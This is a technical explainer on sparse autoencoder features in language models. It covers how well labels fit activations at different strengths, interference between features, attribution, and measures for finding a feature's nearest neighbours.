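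The median firing falls in the lowest bin, where only one firing in 20 is on topic, so a typical firing has nothing to do with the label. But more than half of what the feature adds to the reconstruction goes to on-topic text. Which of these facts matters depends on how the feature is used. If it triggers an alarm at every firing, whatever the strength, 77% of alarms would be false, because only 23% of firings are on topic. With a threshold of 4, 89% of alarms would be correct, but the alarm would miss 42% of the on-topic firings. With a threshold of 6, 99% would be correct, but it would miss 70%.

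The 54% is more relevant for judging what the feature contributes to the model's activity, though it still leaves 46% of the strength off topic. Using it this way relies on the assumption that a firing's effect is proportional to its strength. Bricken and colleagues could defend this for their one-layer model, where a feature's effect on the output scores is roughly linear, but for larger models they describe the case as a set of conjectures and heuristic arguments. Removing a firing of strength *a* from a perfect reconstruction creates a squared error of $a^2$. If a firing's effect is measured by this error instead, and the bins are weighted by the squares of their mean strengths, the label's share rises to about 79%.

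Both Anthropic studies displayed their features with equal numbers of examples from each part of the range. A reader looking at such a display would come away with a figure of roughly 65%, which is not the answer to either question.

### Fit by decile, across hundreds of features

Deciles avoid this false impression because each contains the same number of firings. For the invented feature, the seven lowest deciles all lie below strength 2, so a chart of fit by decile would show seven bars at around 5% where the equal-width chart shows one.

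Paulo and colleagues measured fit this way for more than 500 features. For each, they took ten 32-token passages from every decile of activation strength and added 100 passages on which the feature did not fire. In their *detection* test, a language model is given the label and each passage and predicts whether the feature fires there. In *fuzzing*, it is given passages with some tokens marked and predicts whether the feature fires on those tokens. Detection is less strict, because the label only has to fit the passage as a whole.

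Accuracy fell in the lower deciles for every labelling method, and it fell furthest for labels based only on the top examples. But those labels were the best at ruling out passages on which the feature did not fire. We would expect both results if labels from top examples are too narrow. For example, the label "nuclear weapons" rarely matches a random passage, but it also fails to match the feature's weaker firings on international conflict. Labels written from examples of all strengths cover more of the firings, but Paulo and colleagues found that they can be too broad to mean much.

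They use "sensitivity" to mean the share of the feature's firings that the label covers, because they treat the label as a classifier for the feature. Studies of features usually call something close to this "specificity". The 100 other passages don't measure how often the feature fails to fire when its concept is present, because a random passage seldom contains the concept.

A language model's judgement of fit also only approximates a person's. Paulo and colleagues had people rate 81 labels against 700 passages, on a four-point scale much like the one Templeton and colleagues used. The rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing and 0.59 for detection. These correlations are high enough for comparing large groups of features, but the score for any single feature can still be quite wrong.

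The test has to include passages without firings, because a judge that always predicted "fires" would get 100% in every decile. *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (Mudide, Engels and colleagues, 2024) reports a mild version of this problem. Its SAE consists of many small SAEs and saves computing power by sending each token's activity to only one of them. In a detection test on 1,000 random features, the judge recognised more of the new SAE's firings than those of an ordinary TopK SAE with the same total number of features, but it also wrongly accepted more of the passages without any. The new SAE would therefore have looked better on the deciles alone. Mudide and colleagues suspect that the small SAEs had each learned copies of the same common features, which are easy to recognise and to over-predict.

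### Strengths that separate one concept from another

These tests all start from a label, but you can also start from a set of known concepts and check whether a feature fires at different strengths for each. A feature that responds to both sport and business might still be informative if it fires above 6 only for sport and below 3 only for business.

Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, turned this idea into a *concept separability score*. They used five datasets whose examples come with known categories, such as news stories sorted into world, sport, business and science. For a feature and *k* categories, let $p_1,\dots,p_k$ be the distributions of its activations in each category and let *M* be their average. The score is

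$$D=\sqrt{\frac{H(M)-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}H(p_j)}{\log_2 k}}$$

where *H* is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The numerator is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If all *k* distributions are the same, the average is no more spread out than each of them and *D* is 0. If they do not overlap at all, *D* is 1. In between, *D* is not a percentage of anything. Suppose there are two categories and activations are either weak or strong. If one category has 80% weak activations and the other has 80% strong ones, then *H*(*M*) is 1 bit, each category's entropy is 0.72 bits, and *D* is √0.28, or 0.53.

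The table gives the average score over a layer of Gemma 2 2B, first for the model's own neurons and then for four JumpReLU SAEs.

| | Active per token | Parts of speech | News topics | Emotions | DBpedia topics | Named entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | all | 0.343 | 0.366 | 0.322 | 0.405 | 0.308 |
| SAE, 16,000 features | 285 | 0.425 | 0.567 | 0.389 | 0.543 | 0.511 |
| SAE, 16,000 features | 116 | 0.539 | 0.650 | 0.431 | 0.621 | 0.581 |
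| SAE, 65,000 features | 197 | 0.549 | 0.626 | 0.407 | 0.644 | 0.537 |
| SAE, 65,000 features | 93 | 0.600 | 0.709 | 0.446 | 0.680 | 0.621 |

Every SAE scored higher than the neurons on every dataset, and among SAEs with the same dictionary size, sparser ones scored higher. The same pattern held for an SAE on an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1.

The method probably inflates the difference by automatically giving a score of 1 to any feature whose activations all belong to a single category. Neurons are active on nearly everything, so they rarely qualify. But the definition sets no minimum number of firings, so a feature that fires on just one news story qualifies whatever it represents, and one that fires on two unrelated stories has a one-in-four chance if the four topics are equally common. Sparser SAEs and larger dictionaries are likely to contain more features that fire this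 rarely, so some of the rise in the table may come from rarity rather than cleaner features.

Still, the scores had practical value. Fereidouni and colleagues tried to remove one category from a model's activity while leaving the others intact. At each strength *x*, they estimated the probability that the activation came from the target category *c*, treating all categories as equally common:

$$\pi_c(x)=\frac{p_c(x)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k}p_j(x)}$$

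At each activation strength, the on-topic share of a coloured histogram is the probability that an activation came from the target. The researchers reduced each activation in proportion to this probability, so one with a 90% chance of coming from the target lost 90% of its strength. They left activations at unusual strengths unchanged.

The alternative was to set the most relevant features to zero at every strength. For news topics in the sparser 65,000-feature SAE, both methods reduced accuracy on the target category by 60 percentage points more than on the other categories. But zeroing did more damage to the model, raising its perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) by 4.8, compared with 0.2 for the selective method. Across all models and datasets, average separability correlated with how precisely a method could remove a category, at 0.77 for the four strength-sensitive methods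 and 0.66 for zeroing.

### Can a label predict which firings are strongest?

If strength is what matters most, as the reply on the forum argued, then features that contribute a lot of strength ought to have the best labels. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, found the opposite, by a small margin, in a study of more than 600 SAEs and 28,000 features. They define a feature's *dominance* on a token as its share of all activation there:

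$$\rho_i(x)=\frac{|f_i(x)|}{\sum_j|f_j(x)|}$$

Even in dictionaries with thousands of features, the ten that fire most often account for 7.8% of the activation on a token in the median SAE. A misleading label for one of these therefore misdescribes far more of the total activation than one for a rare feature.

Their test asks whether a label can put texts in the right order:

1. Rank an SAE's features by average dominance, divide them into quarters and pick 20 features from each.
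2. For each feature, give the 20 sequences with the strongest firings to a language model, which writes a label of at most 15 words.
3. From the remaining sequences, take the 20 strongest as the "high" group, the next 20 as the "middle" group and the 20 weakest as the "low" group, which may include sequences without a firing.
4. Show the model the label and one sequence from each group, without the strengths, and have it rank the three. Repeat this 20 times.

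The score is the share of trials in which all three are in the right order. Guessing would give one in six, or 17%.

A ranking test can catch errors that yes-or-no tests, which check whether a feature fires, miss. Zhang and Wang created 80 artificial features and wrote a false description of each that swapped the high and middle strengths but was still right about when the feature fires. Their ranking test scored the true description higher for all 80 features. A test that used predicted strengths on a fixed scale did so for 67, and the yes-or-no tests did so for at most 22.

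On real SAEs, the most dominant quarter of features averaged 61.8% and the other three quarters 64.1%. The dominant quarter averaged lower in 65% of the SAEs. The gap was widest, at 5 to 6 percentage points, for TopK SAEs and a close variant called BatchTopK. JumpReLU and Gated SAEs had no significant gap, which Zhang and Wang think may be because the ones they trained were less sparse. They conclude that some SAEs look clean on standard tests but have "hidden" polysemanticity in the features that contribute most.

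The gap is small, and the way the groups are chosen could be enough to produce one. Dominant features tend to fire often. If a feature fires in 1,000 sequences, both the high and the middle group come from its top 60, so their activations may be almost equally strong and hard to rank even with a perfect label. If it fires in only 80, the same two groups cover much more of its range. Zhang and Wang checked for this by comparing features that fire equally often, and the gap remained. It also remained with longer labels and with a different language model as judge. A further test used 210 SAEs trained on artificial data with known concepts, so it needed no judge. The most dominant features were again less likely to fire on only one concept.

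However, the study covers only features that fire often. To qualify, a feature had to fire in at least 80 sequences. A typical run used 1,600 sequences of 16 tokens each, so the feature had to fire in at least one sequence in 20. A feature that fires on one token in 10,000 would fire in about three of the 1,600 sequences, too few to qualify.

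## What activation strength means, and why weak activations look unrelated

A label that fits a feature's strongest activations often fails on its weakest ones, and Templeton and colleagues suggest several reasons. Strength may reflect how confident the model is that the concept is present, or how typical an example the text is. Other features may interfere with this one. The SAE may have learned a direction that is slightly off, or the label may be wrong. Several of these explanations can apply to the same feature, but each predicts a different kind of weak activation.

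### Confidence and typicality

If strength measures confidence, weak firings should come from text where the concept may be present but there is little evidence for it. A passage about "the bridge" in the fog might weakly activate the Golden Gate Bridge feature, and the activation should rise after the text mentions San Francisco. Weak firings on text that is clearly about something else, such as the transit feature's response to repair instructions, count against this explanation.

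In the Arabic feature's histogram, the on-topic share rises from 25% to 98% as activations get stronger. All of the explanations, including confidence, predict that weak activations are less reliable, so we can't use this rise to tell which one is right. *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation* (2024), a study of image models, treats a feature's mean activation as a measure of the SAE's confidence. This is an interpretation, and a feature could also have a high mean because its activations are on a larger scale.

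Typicality is easy to mistake for confidence because clear examples are often typical ones. Clear but unusual examples help distinguish the two. A penguin is certainly a bird but not a typical one, so a "bird" feature should fire strongly on "penguin" if strength measures confidence, and weakly if it measures typicality. The typicality explanation would be doubtful if the weak firings had no connection to the concept, or if their order didn't match people's ratings of how typical the examples are.

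There is some evidence against the idea that activation strength tracks how typical an item is of its category. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) describes earlier work which found that the internal states of language models group items into categories much as people do, but do not reliably reflect how typical each item is. That work compared whole states, so a single feature could still track typicality. *Beyond a Bag of Features* repeats the comparison with SAE features, but records only whether each one fires, so it doesn't show what strength means.

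In images, strength does seem to track something like how much a concept is present. *ConceptScope* (2025) compared SAE activations with scores from CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a piece of text, and found a correlation of 0.71, which means that strength accounts for about half of the variation in CLIP scores. An image could score high because it is a clear example of the concept or because it is a typical one, so this result fits both explanations.

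### Interference from other features

Suppose that every decoder vector has length 1, that feature A's encoder vector is the same as its decoder vector, and that the model's activity is exactly the sum of its active features. Before any bias or threshold, A's encoder gives

$$d_A\cdot x=a_A+\sum_{j\neq A}\cos(d_A,d_j)\,a_j$$

The first term is A's true strength and the rest is interference. If feature B has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with A and is active at strength 10, it adds 0.3 × 10 = 3. Unless the encoder cancels this, A will fire at strength 3 on text unrelated to its concept. Ten features that each have a cosine similarity of 0.1 with A and are active at strength 3 would together add the same amount.

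*Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) identifies four ways an SAE can deal with this. Training can push the decoder vectors of features that fire together towards right angles. It can also lower A's bias, rescale A's encoder vector, or turn the encoder vector away from the decoder vector. The table gives A's recorded strength under the last three, and under a JumpReLU threshold, when A's true strength is 6 or 0 and B's is 10 or 0.

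| Encoder | Only A present | Both present | Only B present |
|---|---|---|---|
| True strength of A | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| No correction | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| Bias of −3 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Encoder vector scaled by 2/3 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| JumpReLU threshold of 3 | 6 | 9 | 0 |
| Separate encoder direction | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The bias removes the false firing but halves A's strength when A is present alone. Rescaling leaves a false firing of 2. The threshold works better, although it also removes any true activation of 3 or less. Only a separate encoder direction gets all three cases right. In two dimensions, if A's decoder vector is (1, 0) and B's is (0.30, 0.95), the encoder vector (1, −0.31) detects A at full strength without responding to B.

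But this also makes A respond to a third feature, C, whose decoder vector, (0, −1), is at right angles to A's. At strength 10, C now adds 3.1 to A's activation. In a space of *n* dimensions, an encoder vector can be perpendicular to at most *n* − 1 independent directions, and a dictionary usually has many more features than that, so it is impossible to cancel every overlap.

The example also shows that A can fire because of a feature whose decoder vector has no similarity to its own. This effect depends on the product of A's encoder vector and the other feature's decoder vector, which Costa and Tolooshams call cross-talk. Multiplying cross-talk by the other feature's strength gives that feature's contribution to A's activation. Cross-talk can differ in the two directions, so B may affect A much more than A affects B.

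Overlap only matters when features are active together. Costa and Tolooshams define the *effective interference* between two features as

$$I_{ij}=\rho_{ij}\,\pi_{ij}\,M_{ij}$$

where ρ is their cosine similarity, π is the share of tokens on which both fire, and *M* is the average product of their strengths on those tokens. A pair with a cosine of 0.3 that fires together on one token in 1,000, with an average product of 20, scores 0.006. A pair with a cosine of only 0.05 that fires together on a tenth of tokens, with an average product of 2, scores 0.01.

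A single encoder vector also has a more basic limitation, because how much to subtract from A depends on whether B is present, which is uncertain. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, compare this to wet grass, which could come from rain or a sprinkler. A wet roof makes rain more likely, and so makes the sprinkler less likely, even though the grass looks the same. They prove that if features are either on or off, the activity contains random noise, and A and B overlap, then no single encoder vector and bias, followed by any function, can give the exact probability that A is present for every input.

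Their alternative estimates all the features together and repeatedly revises each estimate based on the others. On artificial data, it recovered the true features better than ordinary SAEs did, and its advantage grew as features overlapped more. Some interference may therefore come from the SAE's encoder rather than the language model. Templeton and colleagues also raise the possibility that overlap makes it harder for the model itself to activate its features on the right text.

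*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) indicates how large these overlaps are. About 21 features were active on a token, and the strongest made up about 49% of the total strength. The other active features had an average cosine similarity of 0.18 with the strongest, so a strongest feature with a strength of 10 would add 1.8 along the direction of a typical other active feature. This doesn't prove that interference activated the other features, because features with related meanings also tend to have similar directions, and the average excludes inactive features.

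If interference causes weak activations, they should occur on tokens where another feature with high cross-talk is strongly active, and should get stronger as that feature's activation does. If the other active features contribute almost nothing to a weak activation, something else must explain it.

### A misplaced direction or a wrong label

Even without interference, a feature will fire on the wrong text if its direction mixes two concepts. Suppose the learned direction has a cosine of 0.95 with the labelled concept's direction and 0.31 with an unrelated concept's. At strength 10, the labelled concept will activate the feature at 9.5 and the unrelated one at 3.1. The weak activations should therefore come from the same one or two other concepts. If they are spread over many unrelated topics, a mixed direction is a poor explanation.

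*Sparse but Wrong* (2025) shows how such mixtures can arise. In artificial data where the true features were all at right angles, SAEs that allowed too few active features mixed correlated concepts. A learned direction included some of any concept that tended to appear alongside its own, and a negative amount of any concept that tended to be absent when its own was present. The same happened, with more noise, when the true features overlapped slightly.

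There are therefore at least two possible reasons why the Golden Gate Bridge feature fires weakly on other San Francisco landmarks. The landmarks may be less typical examples of what the feature represents, or the feature may have absorbed part of a "San Francisco" concept because the bridge and the city often appear together. Retraining the SAE with more active features per token could help distinguish these explanations, since it should reduce the mixing of concepts but leave any effect of typicality.

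Misplaced directions may be a bigger problem than poor encoders. Vafaii and colleagues cite controlled experiments by Barin-Pacela and colleagues (2026), who kept an SAE's learned dictionary of directions but replaced its encoder with a method that refines its estimates step by step. The replacement did not close the gap in recovering the true features.

A feature may be fine even if its label is wrong. In that case, another description should fit both its strong and weak activations, as "international conflict" might for a feature labelled "nuclear weapons". A reply to *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* describes a hypothetical feature that combines the Golden Gate Bridge with positive sentiment. Its strongest activations would all be on text about the bridge, while cheerful text on other subjects would activate it weakly. These weak activations would look random to someone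 who thought the feature represented only the bridge.

Sometimes there doesn't seem to be a better description. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) shows a feature from a transcoder, which is similar to an SAE but predicts the output of part of a model instead of reconstructing its own input. The feature fires inside the documentation of Python code in the top seven deciles of its activations, but in the lower deciles it fires in a wide range of contexts unrelated to code. If no description that fits the strong activations does better than chance on the weak ones, a wrong label is probably not the reason the weak ones look unrelated.

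### Why the strongest activations are the most reliable

*The SuperActivator Mechanism* (Goldberg, Stein and colleagues, 2025) studied a similar problem in concept vectors, which are directions that researchers find using labelled examples. A token's score is the product of its activity and the concept vector. The paper compared the scores of tokens labelled as belonging to a concept with those of tokens from images or texts without that concept.

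For each concept, Goldberg and colleagues set a threshold at the 98th percentile of scores for tokens outside the concept. The share of the concept's own tokens above this threshold grew through the early layers of the model but peaked at an average of only about 40%, so most of the concept's tokens were hard to tell from tokens outside it. However, most images that contained the concept had at least one token above the threshold.

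This suggests a simple rule, which is to predict that the concept is present if any token scores above a high threshold. Goldberg and colleagues measured the rule by its F1 score, which combines the share of its positive predictions that are right with the share of true cases it finds. With one type of concept vector for a Llama model, the rule beat the best alternative by 0.06 to 0.14 on all six datasets in their main comparison. On COCO, a collection of photographs, it scored 0.83, compared with 0.69 for asking the model directly and 0.67 for averaging over all tokens.

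For most concepts, detection worked best when only the top 5–10% of the concept's tokens passed the threshold, and lowering the threshold further made the results worse. This is because a single passing token is enough to flag a text. If a text has 20 tokens that belong to the concept and each has an independent 10% chance of passing, at least one will pass 88% of the time. In a text of 200 tokens without the concept, a 2% chance of passing per token gives a false alarm 98% of the time, while a 0.02% chance gives one only 4% of the time. Moderate scores may still carry some information about a token, but they are of little use under this rule.

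Goldberg and colleagues also propose a reason why a few tokens stand out. It involves attention, the part of a language model that lets tokens take in information from one another:

1. Some attention heads, the units that do this, respond to a particular concept. In such a head, tokens that score high on the concept attend most to other tokens that score high.
2. The head adds a weighted average of the scores it attends to back to each token's score. High-scoring tokens therefore gain the most, and the gap between them and the others grows.
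3. After enough layers, almost all the attention goes to the most extreme tokens. The high-scoring tokens then gain nearly equal amounts, so the relative differences between them fade.

In symbols, a token with score $s_i$ gets the new score

$$s_i'=s_i+\lambda\sum_j\alpha_{ij}s_j,\qquad \alpha_{ij}=\frac{e^{\gamma s_is_j}}{\sum_k e^{\gamma s_is_k}}$$

where γ sets how sharply the head focuses and λ how much it adds. Suppose that one token has a score of 4, another has 2 and eight have 0, with γ = 0.1 and λ = 1. One step raises these scores to about 5.6, 3.0 and 0.6. The gap between the top two tokens grows from 2 to 2.6, and the gap between the second and the rest from 2 to 2.4.

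The study found heads of this kind for every concept in every model it examined. Removing them narrowed the gap between the highest scores and the rest more than removing random heads did. The theory explains how some tokens' lead grows, but not why they start out ahead.

These results are for concept vectors, and one of them does not carry over to SAEs. In an appendix, Goldberg and colleagues repeated the detection test with SAE features from CLIP and Gemma, choosing the best feature for each concept. Using the strongest activation worked about as well as the best alternative, scoring 0.578 compared with 0.579 on COCO and 0.428 compared with 0.421 on a collection of student essays. But the share of activations that passed the threshold made little difference. They suggest that SAE training has already suppressed weak responses and shrunk the others, leaving less contrast between strong and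 moderate activations. So there is no general reason to keep only the top 5–10% of an SAE feature's activations.

### The cost of setting weak activations to zero

If weak activations are unreliable, one option is to discard them. For the invented feature in the previous section, setting every activation below strength 2 to zero would remove 70% of its 10,000 firings and raise the on-topic share from 23% to 64%. The feature would also lose 15% of its on-topic firings and 29% of its total strength. But if the reconstruction was perfect before, this would add only about 6% as much squared error as removing the feature altogether. This is consistent with Templeton and colleagues' finding that rounding small activations down to zero adds little error.

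The cost can be much higher if a researcher does this to every feature at once. For *m* vectors of length *a* with an average cosine similarity of *c*, the squared length of their sum is

$$m\,a^2\,\bigl(1+(m-1)\,c\bigr)$$

In the GPT-2 study, the two strongest features on a token had about 59% of the total strength, which leaves roughly 2% for each of the other 19. The average cosine similarity between active features was 0.29. If that also holds among the 19 weak features, removing them all would add about six times (1 + 18 × 0.29) the sum of their individual squared errors, because their vectors point in partly similar directions and the errors don't cancel out.

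Another comment on the forum post suggests hiding activations below about 50% of a feature's maximum, so that a reader sees only what the model is "strongly thinking about". This would make the display cleaner, but it would hide at least 85% of the invented feature's firings. The display could also miss something important, such as deception, if the model represents it through the weak activations of several features together.

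Quirke and colleagues eliminated weak activations by training SAEs and transcoders in which every active feature has a strength of exactly 1. The average feature became easier to label, but the reconstructions got worse and did more damage to the model's predictions. Some features also fired very often. In one layer, the most frequent fired on more than half of all tokens and had no clear meaning, whereas no feature in the ordinary transcoder fired on more than 10%.

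When Quirke and colleagues weighted features by how often they fire, the ordinary versions scored slightly better in their main experiments. (In a single run on a larger model, the binary version kept its lead, with a weighted fuzzing score of 0.80 compared with 0.66.) They suspect that the information once in weak activations had moved into the very frequent features. If so, weak activations carry some information. But the experiment also erased the differences between moderate and strong activations, so it can't show how much of the damage came from losing the weak ones.

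### Why a strong feature may not matter

Templeton and colleagues write that the largest activations have the most impact on the model's behaviour. This is a reasonable assumption about different firings of one feature, since a stronger firing adds more of the same vector. It does not follow that the strongest feature on a token matters most. To estimate a feature's effect on an output, they use its *attribution*:

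$$\text{attribution}_i=a_i(x)\left(g\cdot\frac{d_i}{\|d_i\|}\right)$$

where *g* is the direction in which a small change to the model's activity would most increase the output. A feature with strength 10 that is almost perpendicular to *g*, so that the second factor is 0.01, has an attribution of 0.1. One with strength 1 and a second factor of 0.5 has an attribution of 0.5, five times as much.

In one example, Claude 3 Sonnet had to name the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. Templeton and colleagues ablated each active feature, setting it to zero, and measured how much this changed the model's preference for "Sacramento" over "Albany". The five features with the largest effects were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. A person might use the same concepts to work out the answer, but sorting the features by activation strength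 would have hidden most of them. The Lakers feature was only the 70th most active across the prompt, the California feature was 97th, and the Los Angeles feature was 162nd.

Only three of the ten most strongly active features were among the ten with the largest ablation effects, compared with eight of the ten features with the highest attribution. The effects also depended on the question. When the prompt asked for the biggest rival of Bryant's team, the Kobe Bryant and Lakers features again had large effects, but the California and Los Angeles features had little effect.

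Templeton and colleagues describe the example as somewhat cherry-picked. With other prompts or comparison words, the features with the largest effects were often less informative, such as features for trivia questions in general. The three-in-ten figure comes from one case, so it doesn't estimate how often activation strength is misleading. The case still shows that a list of a token's strongest features can leave out the ones that determine the answer.

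Activation strengths are also hard to compare between features. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that SAE features have different scales, so a few with large typical values can dominate any list of the strongest. Rescaling the features so that their distributions match reduces this problem, but it doesn't show which features matter, because that still depends on their directions.

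### Can strength be used as a quantity?

Carlson (2025), in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, thinks researchers don't yet understand activation strength well enough to use it as a measurement. He proposes using SAE features to find differences between groups of texts, such as answers from people who were or weren't given some information in an experiment. He counts a feature as present if it fires on any token of a text, however strongly, and as absent otherwise.

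This avoids having to define what it means for one answer to contain twice as much of a concept as another. But it gives the weakest firing the same weight as the strongest. For the invented feature, 77% of firings would count as evidence of a concept that isn't there, and a long answer has many chances to contain such a firing. False firings that are equally common in both groups would only make a real difference harder to detect. But if the experiment changed how often people mentioned one of the off-topic subjects, Carlson's method could find a real difference and mislabel it. His procedure tests each label on the texts under study, which may catch some of these errors.

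Carlson himself accepts that strength is useful for writing labels. The concept-removal experiments of Fereidouni and colleagues also support using it, since adjusting each activation according to its strength did far less damage than setting features to zero. Other researchers add strengths together. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), which studies models deliberately trained to have some unusual behaviour, reports both the share of active features that are relevant to the behaviour and those features' share of the total activation. The two figures can differ widely. If 3 out of 150 active features are relevant, they make up 2% of the features but could account for 20% of the activation.

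Such a total is clearly interpretable as the sum of the lengths of the vectors that the features add. It is harder to interpret as the amount of a concept in a text, or as a share of the influence on the model's output. Comparisons within one feature are more reliable, because a stronger activation is usually more likely to fit the label. But these studies don't show that an activation of strength 8 contains twice as much of the concept as one of strength 4, even within the same feature.

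## Computing a feature's nearest neighbours

Activation strengths can't show how a feature differs from others that fire on similar text, so the next step is to find its nearest neighbours. Researchers usually rank other features by how closely their decoder vectors point in the same direction as that feature's. Other measures of similarity sometimes produce very different lists.

### The standard procedure

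1. Divide every decoder vector by its length.
2. Take the dot product of the chosen feature's vector with each of the others. All the vectors now have length 1, so each result is a cosine similarity.
3. Set aside features that never fire.
4. Sort the rest from highest to lowest, and read the labels and example texts of the top ten or so alongside their cosines.

Skipping the first step would favour long vectors. For example, if the chosen feature's vector is (1, 0), its dot product is 2 with (2, 4) and 0.8 with (0.8, 0.6). But (0.8, 0.6) is closer in direction, with a cosine of 0.8 rather than 0.45. The step is unnecessary for some public SAEs, such as those in *Llama Scope*, where He, Shu and colleagues (2024) rescaled every decoder vector to length 1 after training and adjusted the encoders to compensate.

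The third step matters because a dead feature still has a decoder vector and can rank first in the list. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, found that in some of the Gemma Scope SAEs, between 10 and 100 features had a nearest neighbour with a cosine above 0.97. In the one SAE where they examined these features, every such neighbour was dead across more than 250 million tokens.

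The calculation uses only the SAE's weights, so it needs no text. Finding one feature's neighbours in a dictionary of 32,768 features, each with a vector of 4,096 numbers, takes about 134 million multiplications, which a laptop can do in well under a second.

Nearest neighbours aren't always mutual. If three vectors in a plane point at 0, 20 and 30 degrees, the nearest neighbour of the first is the second, but the nearest neighbour of the second is the third. A broad feature can therefore appear on many other features' lists without those features appearing on its own list, so checking the neighbours' lists is useful too.

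As Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, point out, a high decoder cosine means only that two features write in similar directions. It doesn't test whether they fire on the same tokens or whether one affects the other. Other questions need other measures:

| Measure | Question it answers | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
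| Decoder similarity | Do the features change the model's activity in similar ways? | SAE weights |
| Encoder similarity | Do they detect similar patterns in the activity? | SAE weights |
| Co-activation | Do they fire on the same tokens? | A large sample of text |
| Causal similarity | Does removing them change the output in the same way? | Text and many runs of the model |
| Logit-weight similarity | Would they make the same next tokens more likely? | SAE and model weights |
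| Label similarity | Do their descriptions mean similar things? | Labels and a text-embedding model |

### Comparing what features respond to

Encoder similarity is the cosine between two encoder vectors, $\cos(w_i,w_j)$. It can differ a good deal from decoder similarity, because a feature's encoder and decoder vectors often point in quite different directions. In one replication of *Towards Monosemanticity*, the median cosine between them was 0.5, an angle of 60 degrees. Part of the reason is that encoder vectors are angled away from other features to reduce interference, so two encoder vectors can differ just because they are angled away from different features. Zhang and Wang use decoder vectors to look for redundant features, reasoning that the decoder vector specifies what a feature represents and the activation specifies how much of it there is.

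Encoder vectors don't settle which tokens a feature fires on, since that also depends on its bias or threshold. Co-activation measures this directly. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, define it as

$$\rho_{ij}=\frac{\mathrm{E}[f_i f_j]}{\sqrt{\mathrm{E}[f_i^2]\,\mathrm{E}[f_j^2]}}$$

where E is the average over tokens. The result is 0 if the features never fire together and 1 if their activations are always in the same proportion. Bricken and colleagues use the ordinary correlation instead, which subtracts each feature's mean first. For features that rarely fire, the means are close to zero and the two versions nearly agree.

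A researcher who has recorded only whether each feature fires can choose from several more formulas, and the choice matters when one feature fires on many more tokens than the other. Suppose that in a million tokens, feature A fires on 1,000, and feature B fires on 100 of those 1,000 and nowhere else. *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) considers the following five measures, where $n_i$ and $n_j$ are the numbers of tokens on which each feature fires and $n_{ij}$ is the number on which both fire.

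| Measure | Definition | A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard similarity | $n_{ij}/(n_i+n_j-n_{ij})$ | 0.10 |
| Dice score | $2n_{ij}/(n_i+n_j)$ | 0.18 |
| Phi coefficient | Correlation of the two on/off records | 0.32 |
| Overlap coefficient | $n_{ij}/\min(n_i,n_j)$ | 1 |
| Simple matching | Share of tokens on which both fire or neither does | 0.999 |

The last measure is useless for rare features. If A and B had never fired together, it would still be 0.999, because both are off almost all the time. The overlap coefficient shows that B fires only where A does, while Jaccard similarity mostly reflects the difference in how often they fire.

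Only an asymmetric measure can show which of the two features is broader. O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, divide $n_{ij}$ by the first feature's count alone, which gives 0.1 when A is first and 1 when B is first. Bricken and colleagues use a "masked" cosine similarity, which takes activation strengths into account. They compute the cosine between the two features' activations on the tokens where the first fires, then on the tokens where the second fires, and take the larger result. If A and B each fire at a constant strength, the result is 1. They treated features as connected if the similarity was above about 0.4, but they chose that threshold to keep a diagram readable, so it has no special meaning.

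All of these figures depend on the sample, just as density does. A chemistry feature and a cookery feature might both fire on "reduce the liquid", and how often they fire together will depend on how many recipes the sample contains.

### Comparing effects on the output

Two features can fire on the same text and push the model towards different continuations. To compare their effects, Suvorikova and colleagues remove each feature's contribution and record how the output changes:

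$$e_i(x)=F(x-f_i(x)\,d_i)-F(x)$$

Here *F* is the rest of the model, from the layer under study to the output. Causal similarity is then the normalised average product of these changes:

$$s_{ij}=\frac{\mathrm{E}[e_i\cdot e_j]}{\sqrt{\mathrm{E}\|e_i\|^2\;\mathrm{E}\|e_j\|^2}}$$

This is expensive, because the model has to run again for every feature and every text. But if the rest of the model is linear, so that it multiplies any change in activity by a fixed matrix *J*, the formula simplifies:

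$$s_{ij}=\rho_{ij}\,\cos(Jd_i,Jd_j)$$

If two features have a co-activation of 0.5 and their decoder vectors have a cosine of 0.8 after passing through *J*, their causal similarity is 0.4. Causal similarity can't exceed co-activation, so features that never fire together score zero even if they would have identical effects. Real language models aren't linear, so the formula is only an approximation for them, and it holds when each feature's contribution is small.

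The matrix can also change the angles. For example, decoder vectors in the directions (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) have a cosine of 0.98. If later layers ignore the first coordinate, only 0.1 and −0.1 remain, so two features that look like near-duplicates push the output in opposite directions. Conversely, *J* can map two perpendicular vectors onto the same one.

Comparing features by their logit weights takes less compute. Logits are the scores for possible next tokens that a model converts into probabilities. Bricken and colleagues multiply a feature's decoder vector by the remaining weights of their one-layer model, which gives one logit weight for each token in the vocabulary. The correlation between two features' logit weights is their logit-weight similarity. In a deeper model, this method leaves out everything that later layers do with the feature.

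### Comparing labels and tokens

A text-embedding model maps texts with similar meanings to nearby vectors, so the cosine between the vectors for two labels measures how similar the descriptions are. This works even for features from different models, whose decoder vectors can't be compared directly, and it lets a researcher search a dictionary by topic. However, any mistake in the labels affects the measured similarity. The hundred-odd features that Bricken and colleagues found for "the" would be nearly identical by this measure if they were all labelled "the word *the*".

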